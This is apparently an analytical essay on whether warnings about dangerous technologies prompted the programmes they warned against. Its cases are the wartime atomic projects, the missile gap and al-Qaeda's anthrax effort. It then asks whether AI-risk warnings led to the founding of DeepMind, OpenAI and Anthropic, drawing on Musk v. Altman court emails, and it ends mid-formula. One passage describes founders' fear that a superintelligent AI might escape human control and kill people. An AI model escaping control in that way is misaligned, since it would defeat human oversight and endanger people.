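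But the two governments had different expectations about when a bomb would be ready. In December 1941, when the German invasion of the Soviet Union was in trouble, an order went out in Germany to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. German Army Ordnance decided that uranium could not affect the outcome and handed the project to the civilian Research Council. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944.

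The German army's forecast was more accurate than Bush's. The first American test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, even though the United States had spent about $2 billion and nobody had bombed its factories. Bush's optimism may have helped start the American programme, because a weapon expected only after the war would have been much harder to justify.

Japanese officials were even more pessimistic than the Germans. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a navy committee that met several times between July 1942 and March 1943 concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb, but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. It thought Japan would need ten years. Weapons and Warfare adds that the committee expected a bomb to take half of Japan's copper output and a tenth of its electric power,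 and recommended moving people to radar instead.

Even so, Japan did not stop completely. Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum's *Let's Look at the Special Exhibit* dates a new navy project at Kyoto Imperial University to May 1943, two months after the committee's last meeting. The army had its own project until air raids badly damaged the laboratory. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center (2007) reports that Japan obtained only about 500 kilograms of uranium during the war, when it would have needed more than 100 tons, and spent about one four-hundredth as much as the United States.

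Britain had the opposite problem. Its MAUD Committee believed that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, but Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that wartime Britain could not build the plants to produce the material. Brown recounts in a chapter on British and American nuclear cooperation that, a year after the MAUD report, the country did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. British scientists moved to North America, and production took place in the United States.

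| Country | First official group | Expected date of a bomb | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1939 | 1944 | About $2 billion |
| Britain | Spring 1940 | End of 1943 | Not enough for a pilot plant |
| Germany | April 1939 | Too late to affect the war | About 10 million marks |
| Japan | July 1942 (navy) | About ten years away | About 1/400 of American spending |

Officials in all four countries had heard that a bomb might be possible and that an enemy might be working on one, so the warnings can't explain why only the United States built factories. Resources and expected timing explain it better. British officials expected a bomb before the war ended but could not build the factories, and the Japanese navy committee thought Japan had neither the time nor the resources. Only the American government had the resources and expected to finish in time.

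Germany is a harder case because it could afford a large weapons programme. The American plutonium factories cost about $390 million, which Popp and colleagues put at roughly half the total cost of the V-2. They think Germany could just about have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by the middle of 1940, though they consider success very unlikely. Germany could not have afforded a uranium bomb, since the American enrichment plants cost three times as much as the V-2. So it probably had the capacity to gamble on a small plutonium programme, but in mid-1940 it had just defeated France and did not seem to need a new weapon.

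Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's account of what German scientists knew. They argue that nobody in Germany produced an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, so officials had no scientific basis for a decision, and that the February 1942 review contained no serious work on how a bomb would function. Karlsch and Walker point to a draft patent application from 1941 in which the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described a plutonium bomb. Both could be right, because an idea in a patent application is much less than a worked-out design. If Popp and colleagues are right, Germany mainly lacked a calculation like the one that had persuaded Bush, and its pessimism about timing resulted partly from that lack.

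Expected timing also depends on capacity. The Japanese estimate of ten years, for example, must have reflected how little copper, electricity and uranium the country had. Treating timing and capacity as separate causes and asking which mattered more would therefore be a mistake.

### The same fear in Berlin

Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that German physicists also worried increasingly about an American atomic bomb while Szilard and Einstein worried about a German one. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's leading theorist, used this fear. In June 1942 he told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and other leaders that many of the best American laboratories were working on uranium, and that atomic energy might play a decisive part if the war with America lasted several years.

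Walker explains that the scientists needed official support to keep their funding and to avoid being sent to the front. Heisenberg's argument helped them get this support, but he did not promise a bomb in time for the war. Speer supported the research without ordering an industrial effort, so this warning kept a small project going.

American journals' silence about fission had alerted Flerov, but it had little effect in Japan or Germany. The Japanese committee noticed it but still thought that no country could finish a bomb in time. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that the Germans seem to have missed it. After the war, while the British were holding him and nine other scientists at a country house, Otto Hahn did remark on the silence. Most of the group had assumed for years that they were ahead, and they reacted to the news of Hiroshima with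 disbelief.

### The missile gap

A false alarm reduces the problem of common causes, because a danger that doesn't exist can't have prompted both the warning and the preparations.

One example began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched Sputniks I and II, the first artificial satellites. A CIA history (1975) describes how these events prompted a new intelligence estimate, which judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. Over the next few years, many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a disparity known as the "missile gap".

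American agencies disagreed about how many. The forecasts in this table date from 1960 and come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row gives later estimates, made with much better information. They cover dates a few months later than the forecasts do.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs ready in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
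| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimates | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

US estimates of the missile gap were corrected during 1961. According to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, studied satellite photographs in January and could not find the large Soviet launchers. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* reported that McNamara's background briefing to reporters soon afterwards embarrassed the new administration, since President Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness. That summer the agencies' figures still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The September estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic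 Missile Forces* (1961), was a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Kennedy then wanted the world to know the United States was ahead. Reeves describes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* how Kennedy sent Gilpatric to give a speech about American nuclear strength and edited the speech himself, line by line.

The warning was partly true, because the Soviet Union was building missiles. According to another estimate from the Office of the Historian, it had about 220 launchers finished or under construction by October 1963. But it still had fewer launchers ready to fire than the CIA had expected it to have by the middle of 1961.

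The United States kept expanding its missile force after the correction. Gresham writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, was pressing for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The country eventually built roughly 1,000, which was still at least 40 times the number of Soviet launchers in the September 1961 estimate. McNamara was planning for future Soviet missiles as well as existing ones, so some excess was reasonable. But if the supposed gap had been the main reason for building missiles, its disappearance would probably have led to much larger cuts.

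One explanation is that the build-up mostly had other causes. Sputnik demonstrated Soviet rocketry and would have alarmed Americans even if every intelligence estimate had been accurate. The Air Force also had an interest in a large missile force, which it would operate. Its estimates of Soviet missiles were the highest in both years, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This suggests that the desire for more missiles may have influenced the warnings as well as resulting from them. Missile manufacturers also stood to gain, though their influence on the decisions is harder to judge.

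Another possibility is that the warning did cause much of the build-up, and that the programme was hard to stop once it had budgets, factories and supporters. Something similar seems to have happened with the Manhattan Project. Early in the war Peierls studied German scientific journals and found no sign of a crash programme, which he called "reassuring", but work on the bomb continued. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the American project was so large that nobody could seriously have considered stopping it.

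American missile plans from before August 1957 could help test these explanations. If other causes mattered most, the plans should already have included a force of roughly the size the country later built. If the warning mattered most, the planned force should have been much smaller and should have grown when the alarming estimates came out. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the estimates from that of Sputnik, because they came out so soon after it.

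### The al-Qaeda memorandum

People who take up a dangerous technology because of a warning rarely admit it in writing. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of the terrorist group al-Qaeda, did so in a message of 15 April 1999 to its military chief, Muhammad Atef. A Wall Street Journal reporter found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of it. Zawahiri wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them", which he said the enemy did by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to produce.

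Zawahiri's message is close to conclusive evidence that public warnings attracted al-Qaeda's interest. He wrote privately, before anyone knew the outcome, and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies with the idea. He did have some reason to exaggerate how easy the weapons were to make, since he wanted his colleague's help. The message does not name a particular warning, but the Combating Terrorism Center suggests it was a television appearance in November 1997 in which William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a bag of sugar to illustrate how little anthrax could devastate Washington.

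There is evidence for other causes too. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack was a demonstration, though of a chemical weapon. Harmouch (2026) argues that al-Qaeda had long wanted such weapons. Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, a year before the memorandum. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* reports that members also wanted the weapons to deter the United States, and thought nuclear weapons would be the most convincing deterrent.

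These accounts are easy to reconcile if the warnings affected which weapon al-Qaeda pursued. Its leaders already wanted some weapon of mass destruction, and repeated American statements may have led Zawahiri to consider biological ones. He might have thought of them anyway after reading about Aum Shinrikyo, which had tried to use them. The memorandum is good evidence of what drew his attention to these weapons, but not of how long he would otherwise have taken to notice them.

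Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist complained about money and achieved little, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had to abandon the work when American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. An American commission later concluded that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought, but al-Qaeda never produced a usable weapon. Zawahiri had evidently believed the false claim that such weapons were easy to make. The warning probably contributed to the start of a small programme, but al-Qaeda still lacked the experts it needed.

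### What a few dissimilar cases can establish

Germany and Japan show that a warning to officials does not always lead to a large programme, even in a country at war. The V-2 suggests that a large weapons programme can also start without a warning.

It is harder to show that capacity and expected timing explain the difference. By Fearon's count, four countries and two possible causes leave 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki 2005) also compares the scientists' motives and institutional support, and adding those two causes would reduce the figure to −1. The best evidence for the explanation is therefore that officials at the time gave timing or resources as reasons, in the German order of December 1941, the Japanese committee's conclusions and Anderson's advice to Churchill. These statements would be good evidence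 even if only one of the countries had considered building a bomb.

The British and American decisions also influenced each other, so for some purposes they are better treated as a single case. Britain could give up production partly because the United States was willing to take it on, and the United States had acted partly because of Britain's report. If the Americans had refused to help, Churchill might have tried to build a small plant anyway.

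A handful of cases can't tell us how often warnings lead to programmes, even if the cases are chosen at random. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) use simulations to show that random choice can produce very unrepresentative samples when the samples are very small. If exactly half of all warnings led to large programmes, someone who picked five at random would still have a 37.5 per cent chance of finding that at least four ended the same way. Nobody has a complete list of warnings to choose from either, and Gisselquist points out in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that advice on choosing cases tends to assume such a list exists.

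All four fission cases took place during the Second World War, and comparing only wartime cases could bias the result in the same way as looking only at East Asia. The Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) notes that people who worked on the Manhattan Project have said the United States could never have built the bomb in peacetime, because Congress restricted federal spending. War makes governments more willing to spend, but it also makes them reject projects that will take too long. In peacetime, a government that expected a weapon to take ten years might have less money for it but no reason to think it would come too late.

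## AI-risk warnings and the founding of the leading AI laboratories

The fission cases depended on whether a government would pay for factories. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a few researchers and a few rich backers, without needing official approval, so a warning that convinced ten people could have been enough to start a laboratory. Habryka's claim that the AI-risk community played "a pretty substantial role" in founding all three is therefore more plausible than a similar claim about a bomb programme.

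*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* contains two complaints. Habryka's is about the founding of the labs. He argues that people concerned about AI risk have been responsible for a very large fraction of progress towards AGI, which suggests that their concern made a difference. He concedes that other traits common in the community, such as intelligence or openness to weird ideas, might explain this, but thinks that somewhat less likely. His colleague Ben Pace complains that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the main projects getting resources from the community, which could be true even if both would have existed without the community's support.

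The concession deserves more weight than he gives it. In 2010 few people took general AI seriously, and those who did were more likely than others both to read about its dangers and to try to build it. They would have ended up in the laboratories whether or not the warnings had influenced them. To test the claim, we need to know who decided to found each laboratory and why.

### Fear of AI and fear of a rival

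Founders who acted out of fear could have feared the technology itself or a rival. Those who feared the technology thought an AI much cleverer than people might escape their control and kill them, whoever had built it. Those who feared a rival thought some company or person might get the technology first and have too much power. Only fear of the technology is plainly an effect of AI-risk warnings, because someone who had never read Yudkowsky could still dislike the idea of Google owning the most powerful machine in the world.

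In practice, fear of the technology and fear of a rival are hard to tell apart. Someone who fears the technology but thinks nobody can stop it has a reason to want careful people to build it first, so he will behave much like someone who just wants to win. It helps to look at what people did when the two fears would lead to different choices. Fear of the technology is a reason for regulation, secrecy and delay, even for one's own side, while fear of a rival is a reason for speed.

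### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, when most researchers avoided the subject. Of the three, Legg had the closest ties to AI-risk writing. In 2006 he argued on his blog about whether anyone could prove a powerful AI safe. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines, and the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, the non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky, gave him a $10,000 prize. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen.

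Legg had therefore heard the warnings and believed them, but it is much less clear that they made him want to build AI. He had already worked at a start-up that was trying to build it around 2000, and he has said that a book by Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about exponential growth in computing, persuaded him that the goal was within reach. Given this history, he could easily have founded an AI company even if he had not been afraid of AI.

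Hassabis seems to have needed even less persuading. He was a chess prodigy who designed computer games as a teenager, ran his own games company and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. He has described all this as preparation for building AI. Successful people often see more of a plan in their early lives than they had, but his account is believable because it is unusual to go from running a games company to studying neuroscience.

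There is better evidence that the AI-risk community helped DeepMind raise its early money than that it shaped the founders' ambitions. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran in San Francisco, and used the trip to meet Peter Thiel, an investor and then the institute's main donor. Thiel's venture fund became an early backer of DeepMind. In the 2023 post crediting Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI, Altman also said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss AGI.

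This shows that people who warned about AI helped build the network through which the money came, but not that fear motivated the investment. The summit attracted enthusiasts as well as worriers, and Thiel backed many futuristic technologies. The link between fear and investment is clearer for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He then invested in DeepMind, and has said he invests in AI companies partly to have a say in how carefully they work. Musk also invested, and said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

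If all these people had refused, Hassabis and Legg would have had to look for money elsewhere. Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also invested in DeepMind and has no obvious connection with AI-risk writing. Google bought the company for several hundred million dollars in 2014, but by then DeepMind had a system that learned to play video games. In 2010 it had only a plan that most investors would have found absurd. Without the summit, the founders might have started a year or two later, started with fewer people, or stayed in universities. The evidence isn't good enough to choose confidently between these possibilities, because most of it comes from interviews that the participants gave after DeepMind had become famous. A list of the investors the founders approached in 2010, with their answers, would help most.

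### OpenAI

For OpenAI, we have private documents from the time because of a lawsuit. Musk, who helped found the laboratory in December 2015, sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying its mission as a non-profit. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the parties submitted hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

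On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims, and the judge accepted this, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the jurors had found Musk's account of the company's origins not credible, but Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026), which reports the remark, also states that the jurors never reached the merits. The verdict therefore did not settle anybody's motives. Even a ruling on the merits would have revealed little about those motives, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a commitment, and they could have kept or broken it whatever they had feared in 2015.

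#### The emails of 2015

The most important document is an email that Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. Altman wrote that he had thought a lot about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could recruit many of the top fifty or so people, and that a non-profit could hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

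Altman's opening is close to smoking-gun evidence that the warnings influenced him, because somebody who saw AI only as a business opportunity would have little reason to ask whether anyone could stop it. But the reason he gives for building it is Google. If he hadn't thought AI dangerous, it would have mattered less who built it, and if nobody had been ahead, he would have had no need to hurry. The warnings and the rival could therefore each have been necessary.

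Altman may have chosen his words to suit Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI. But that February Altman had published his own warning about superhuman machines, which praised *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that set out many of the AI-risk arguments. Musk had recommended the same book in August 2014 and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both men had therefore publicly endorsed Bostrom's warning before they had a laboratory to promote.

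In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He proposed that the laboratory try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people shared the technology seemed safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". Altman suggested five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who was already a large donor to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money or career.

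The same email mentions a letter about regulation. Altman thought it best to release the letter after the laboratory had got going, along with some thoughts about what constraints the world needed for safety. Musk agreed to everything. The two fears supported different choices here, and the founders put the laboratory first. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Altman still proposed in October that a safety board should act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws.

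Both fears also appear in an email Musk sent that November, which Field summarises. He called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and said that he should act on this belief, even if it left him less time for SpaceX and Tesla. He also suggested naming the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of DeepMind, which Google had by then owned for almost two years.

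#### What the founders said later

Musk's testimony suggests that his fear of Google came from his fear of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours his own species. The two men seem to have disagreed about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. If Musk remembers this correctly, he distrusted Google partly because Page did not share his fear of the technology, so the rivalry was connected to the warnings about AI rather than purely commercial.

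Sam Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI should be under the control of one person" (*Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies*, The Irish Times, 2026). He meant this to apply to anyone, however good their intentions.

Each man gave the account that helped his case. Musk needed to show that OpenAI had a charitable mission that could be betrayed, and Altman needed Musk to appear to want power for himself. An email that Musk wrote in April 2016, long before the dispute, is better evidence. In it he said that powerful technologies are double-edged, that it was wise to approach AI with caution, and that no one company or person should control it. "That is why we created OpenAI", he added. The email supports both his later account and Altman's.

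After 2015, fear of the rival lab, DeepMind, takes up more of the record. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis could create one, but objected that the proposed company structure would let Musk do the same. In a December 2018 message included in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*, Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis".

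We can't tell from these later messages why the founders acted in 2015, and the messages may also distort our picture of the years they do cover. Lawyers chose the exhibits for a case about money and control, so messages on those subjects are bound to be over-represented. Neither side would have gained much by submitting a long discussion of Bostrom's book from the summer of 2015, even if one existed. Musk's first reply also suggests that much was said in conversation rather than in writing.

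#### Ambition and replacement

The founders had other reasons to want an AI laboratory. Brockman has traced his interest in AI to an essay by Alan Turing he read when he was young. Sutskever had worked on deep learning for years and had a good job doing it at Google. The 2017 fight over control shows how much the leadership mattered to some of them. Altman testified that Musk once asked for 90 per cent of the equity. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman they could not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But ambition doesn't rule out fear, because people can want power over a technology when they are afraid of what others would do with it.

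Without the AI-risk warnings, OpenAI would probably not have had Musk as its founding donor. He already had two demanding companies, and he gave the existential threat as his reason for taking on a third project. He gave about $38 million. Fortune (2024) reports OpenAI's own figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Most of the money therefore came from other people, though some of them may have joined because he had. Without Musk, Altman would have had to find another famous backer, which he was good at doing.

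OpenAI also had an offer of commercial support nine months after its launch. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million and OpenAI's advice on what to deploy in Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI already had well-known researchers by then, so the offer does not show that Microsoft would have paid to create such a laboratory.

Without the warnings, Altman might still have started an AI project at Y Combinator. It seems less likely that he would have made it a non-profit that aimed explicitly at general AI, with Musk's name attached, in 2015. There is therefore a fairly good case that the warnings were necessary for OpenAI in the form it took, but a weaker one that they were necessary for any well-funded new AI laboratory to appear in those years.

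### Safety as a way to recruit

The emails confirm what many people suspect, that the founders used talk of safety and humanity to attract staff and money. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that the announcement should appeal mainly to the research community. He wanted to shift the discussion "towards being about humanity winning", and called this the best way to become a leading research institution. In December Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. He also wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion rather than $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook.

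They needed to offer something other than pay. In a summary sent in February 2016, also in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman wrote that the founding team had initially been offered $175,000 each, plus stock in Y Combinator. Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. When Altman heard on the day of the announcement that DeepMind was preparing massive counteroffers, he asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He then reported that the team felt great and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

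If the message persuaded researchers to turn down better-paid jobs, it helped to create OpenAI whether or not its writers were sincere. It matters more which part of the message persuaded them. The draft announcement says that a non-profit can ignore financial returns, that AI should extend individual human wills and that its power should not belong to a few. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. The message is closer to fear of a rival than to fear of AI, and it would have appealed to many idealistic engineers who had never read about AI risk.

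In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents warned Musk that the founders' plan to make AI open might increase the danger, and sent him a post from Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the AI-risk community. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He summarised the post's argument that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and AI improves itself very suddenly, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe one. He agreed that it would make sense to become less open later, but thought sharing everything was right for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The founders understood the AI-risk arguments well, but at this point the need for staff influenced their decisions more.

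### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had worried about AI for longer than those of the other two laboratories, and had described their worries in more detail. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021. Dario had been debating the dangers of superintelligence since at least 2013. In 2016 he and Chris Olah, another founder, co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with others, which turned some of the general worries into research questions. He has said that the group that left OpenAI all believed that models would keep improving as they got larger, and that someone also had to work on making them safe.

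Anthropic's early funding supports the same conclusion, because its first investors were unusually worried about the technology it was building. Tallinn led the first large investment, $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, was then one of the largest donors to effective altruism.

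There were personal ties too. In a 2017 email in Field's list, Shivon Zilis told Musk what Altman had said about Holden Karnofsky, a leader of effective altruism. Karnofsky reportedly disliked OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company and had potentially offered it more money to remain a non-profit. He is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. The account is third-hand, but it shows how closely the laboratory's leaders and this group of donors were connected three years before the split.

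Founders who leave a company usually say they left on principle. Amodei and his colleagues had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over who should run things and how far to trust them. Their commercial prospects were excellent, since several of them had led the work on GPT-3 and by 2021 investors could see what such models did. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019 and Character.AI in 2021 with ordinary commercial aims and raised the money they needed. The team behind GPT-3 could surely have done the same. Commercial opportunity can thus explain why such a group was able to start a company, but it doesn't explain why these people left together or why they turned first to Tallinn. Concern about safety is a better explanation for both.

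Habryka accepted that Anthropic's leaders had a safety plan, but the plan itself worried him. As he described it, they would do a lot of research on making AI more capable so that they would have "a seat at the table" when it became dangerous, and would then behave more carefully than the others. Unless one trusted them to do that, he wrote, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race. The plan combines the two fears in the same way as Altman's 2015 email. The reasoning in both is that the technology is dangerous and will come anyway, so better people should be among those who build it. In 2021, the less trusted builders included OpenAI.

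### Builders who were not afraid

The warnings cannot have been necessary for founding AI laboratories in general, since people who rejected them founded some of the largest. Facebook opened its laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has long dismissed the idea that AI might exterminate people. According to a journalist's inquiry that reached Musk in 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Google had a deep-learning group, Google Brain, by 2011, before it bought DeepMind.

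Hinton, LeCun and many others had also spent decades on neural networks with no help from AI-risk writers. As a result, according to Brockman's salary figures, Google, Facebook and Apple were already bidding hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for people who could do this work. In their email of September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever criticised AI experts who thought safety was not an issue because they did not really believe they would build AGI. If that was the usual attitude, most of the field was making progress without taking the warnings seriously.

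But this reply is weaker than it seems, because the large companies were paying for research to improve image recognition, translation and advertising. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general AI when few established researchers would admit to wanting it. People who wrote about AI risk had to take general AI seriously to make their arguments, so a reader could come away excited rather than frightened. This may be what Altman meant when he credited Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI. If so, the warnings affected the laboratories' goals more than the supply of people who could pursue them.

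### Grading the evidence

The table separates evidence that the warnings influenced people from evidence that the warnings were necessary. They count as necessary here if, without them, no similar laboratory would have existed within about two years of the actual founding.

| Laboratory | Evidence of influence | Evidence of necessity | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Strong for Legg and Tallinn, weak for Hassabis | Weak to moderate, mainly through early funding | Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build general AI |
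| OpenAI | Strong for Altman and Musk | Moderate | Distrust of Google, and the founders' ambition |
| Anthropic | Strong for the founders and first investors | Moderate to strong, given that OpenAI existed | Commercial prospects after GPT-3 |

The three rows aren't independent, because each later laboratory was partly a response to the one before. Altman and Musk wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Google was the leader partly because it owned DeepMind. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI and done some of their best-known research there. Treating the three laboratories as separate confirmations of Habryka's claim therefore counts some of the evidence more than once.

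The chain also means that fear of a rival can be an indirect effect of the warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that DeepMind needed the AI-risk community to get started, and a 60 per cent chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without DeepMind. There is then an 18 per cent chance, by this route alone, that OpenAI would not have been founded without the warnings, even if Altman and Musk feared only Google. Some of the alarm that later led Musk to oppose DeepMind also came from one of its founders, Hassabis, who met Musk in 2012 and told him that AI was one of the threats to his plans for Mars.

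### Why founding a laboratory is not yet acceleration

A new laboratory speeds up AI only if its work would otherwise have been done later. In 2015 Altman planned to recruit from the fifty or so best people in the field, most of whom already worked in AI research. Sutskever left Google to join OpenAI, and a few months later Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow from Google as well. If such people would have made the same discoveries just as quickly where they were, founding OpenAI did little to speed up AI.

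OpenAI could still have sped up AI development by paying for work that Google would not have paid for, by giving researchers more freedom, or by making Google hurry. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had since moved to Tesla, suggested another way in a January 2018 email that Field quotes. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free". If he was right, OpenAI could have hastened the Google win it was founded to prevent, even without building anything important itself.

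At the end of 2018, Musk said OpenAI had a 0 per cent chance of mattering compared with DeepMind and Google unless it changed dramatically. He added "Not 1%" and said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He was a disappointed former leader and turned out to be wrong, but he knew the laboratory well. Three years after OpenAI's founding, a well-informed person could therefore believe that it had not affected the race. If it later brought important milestones forward, that depended heavily on decisions about money and research made after 2015, which may have had little to do with the founders' fears.

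Fear of AI may also have kept some people from founding laboratories. Jacobs reports in *Musk vs. OpenAI trial begins with internal emails* that Musk told lawyers he had avoided launching an AI company until 2023 because he was afraid it would do more harm than good, and that he later thought this naive. His part in founding OpenAI casts some doubt on this claim, as does Altman's testimony that Musk had also started a competing AI effort at Tesla. Still, xAI, which Musk launched in 2023, might have existed years earlier if he had been less afraid. Others who could have founded an AI laboratory may have decided against it. They would have left no company and probably no emails in a court file, so a history of the laboratories that exist will tend to miss any delay the warnings caused.

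## Whether deep learning would have scaled without AI-risk warnings

Large companies were already funding deep learning when the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic joined the field, so most of it would have developed without AI-risk warnings. But without the warnings, there might not have been anyone willing, as early as 2020, to commit a huge amount of computing hardware to a single language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text.

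### Progress that needed no warning

The first cheap hardware for deep learning was made for video games. A graphics processor draws a scene by doing thousands of similar calculations at once, and training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right answer for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Google bought the three researchers' small company the following year.

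Researchers at Google designed the *transformer*, the network behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and published it in 2017. Older networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words together, so engineers can split the training across many processors. Google soon used transformers in its search engine, which gave it a commercial reason to keep improving them.

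Baidu, the Chinese search company, came close to the discovery that later justified spending so much on language models. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They took leading network designs, trained them on samples of data that roughly doubled in size each time, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. The error fell along a power law:

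error ≈ α × m^β

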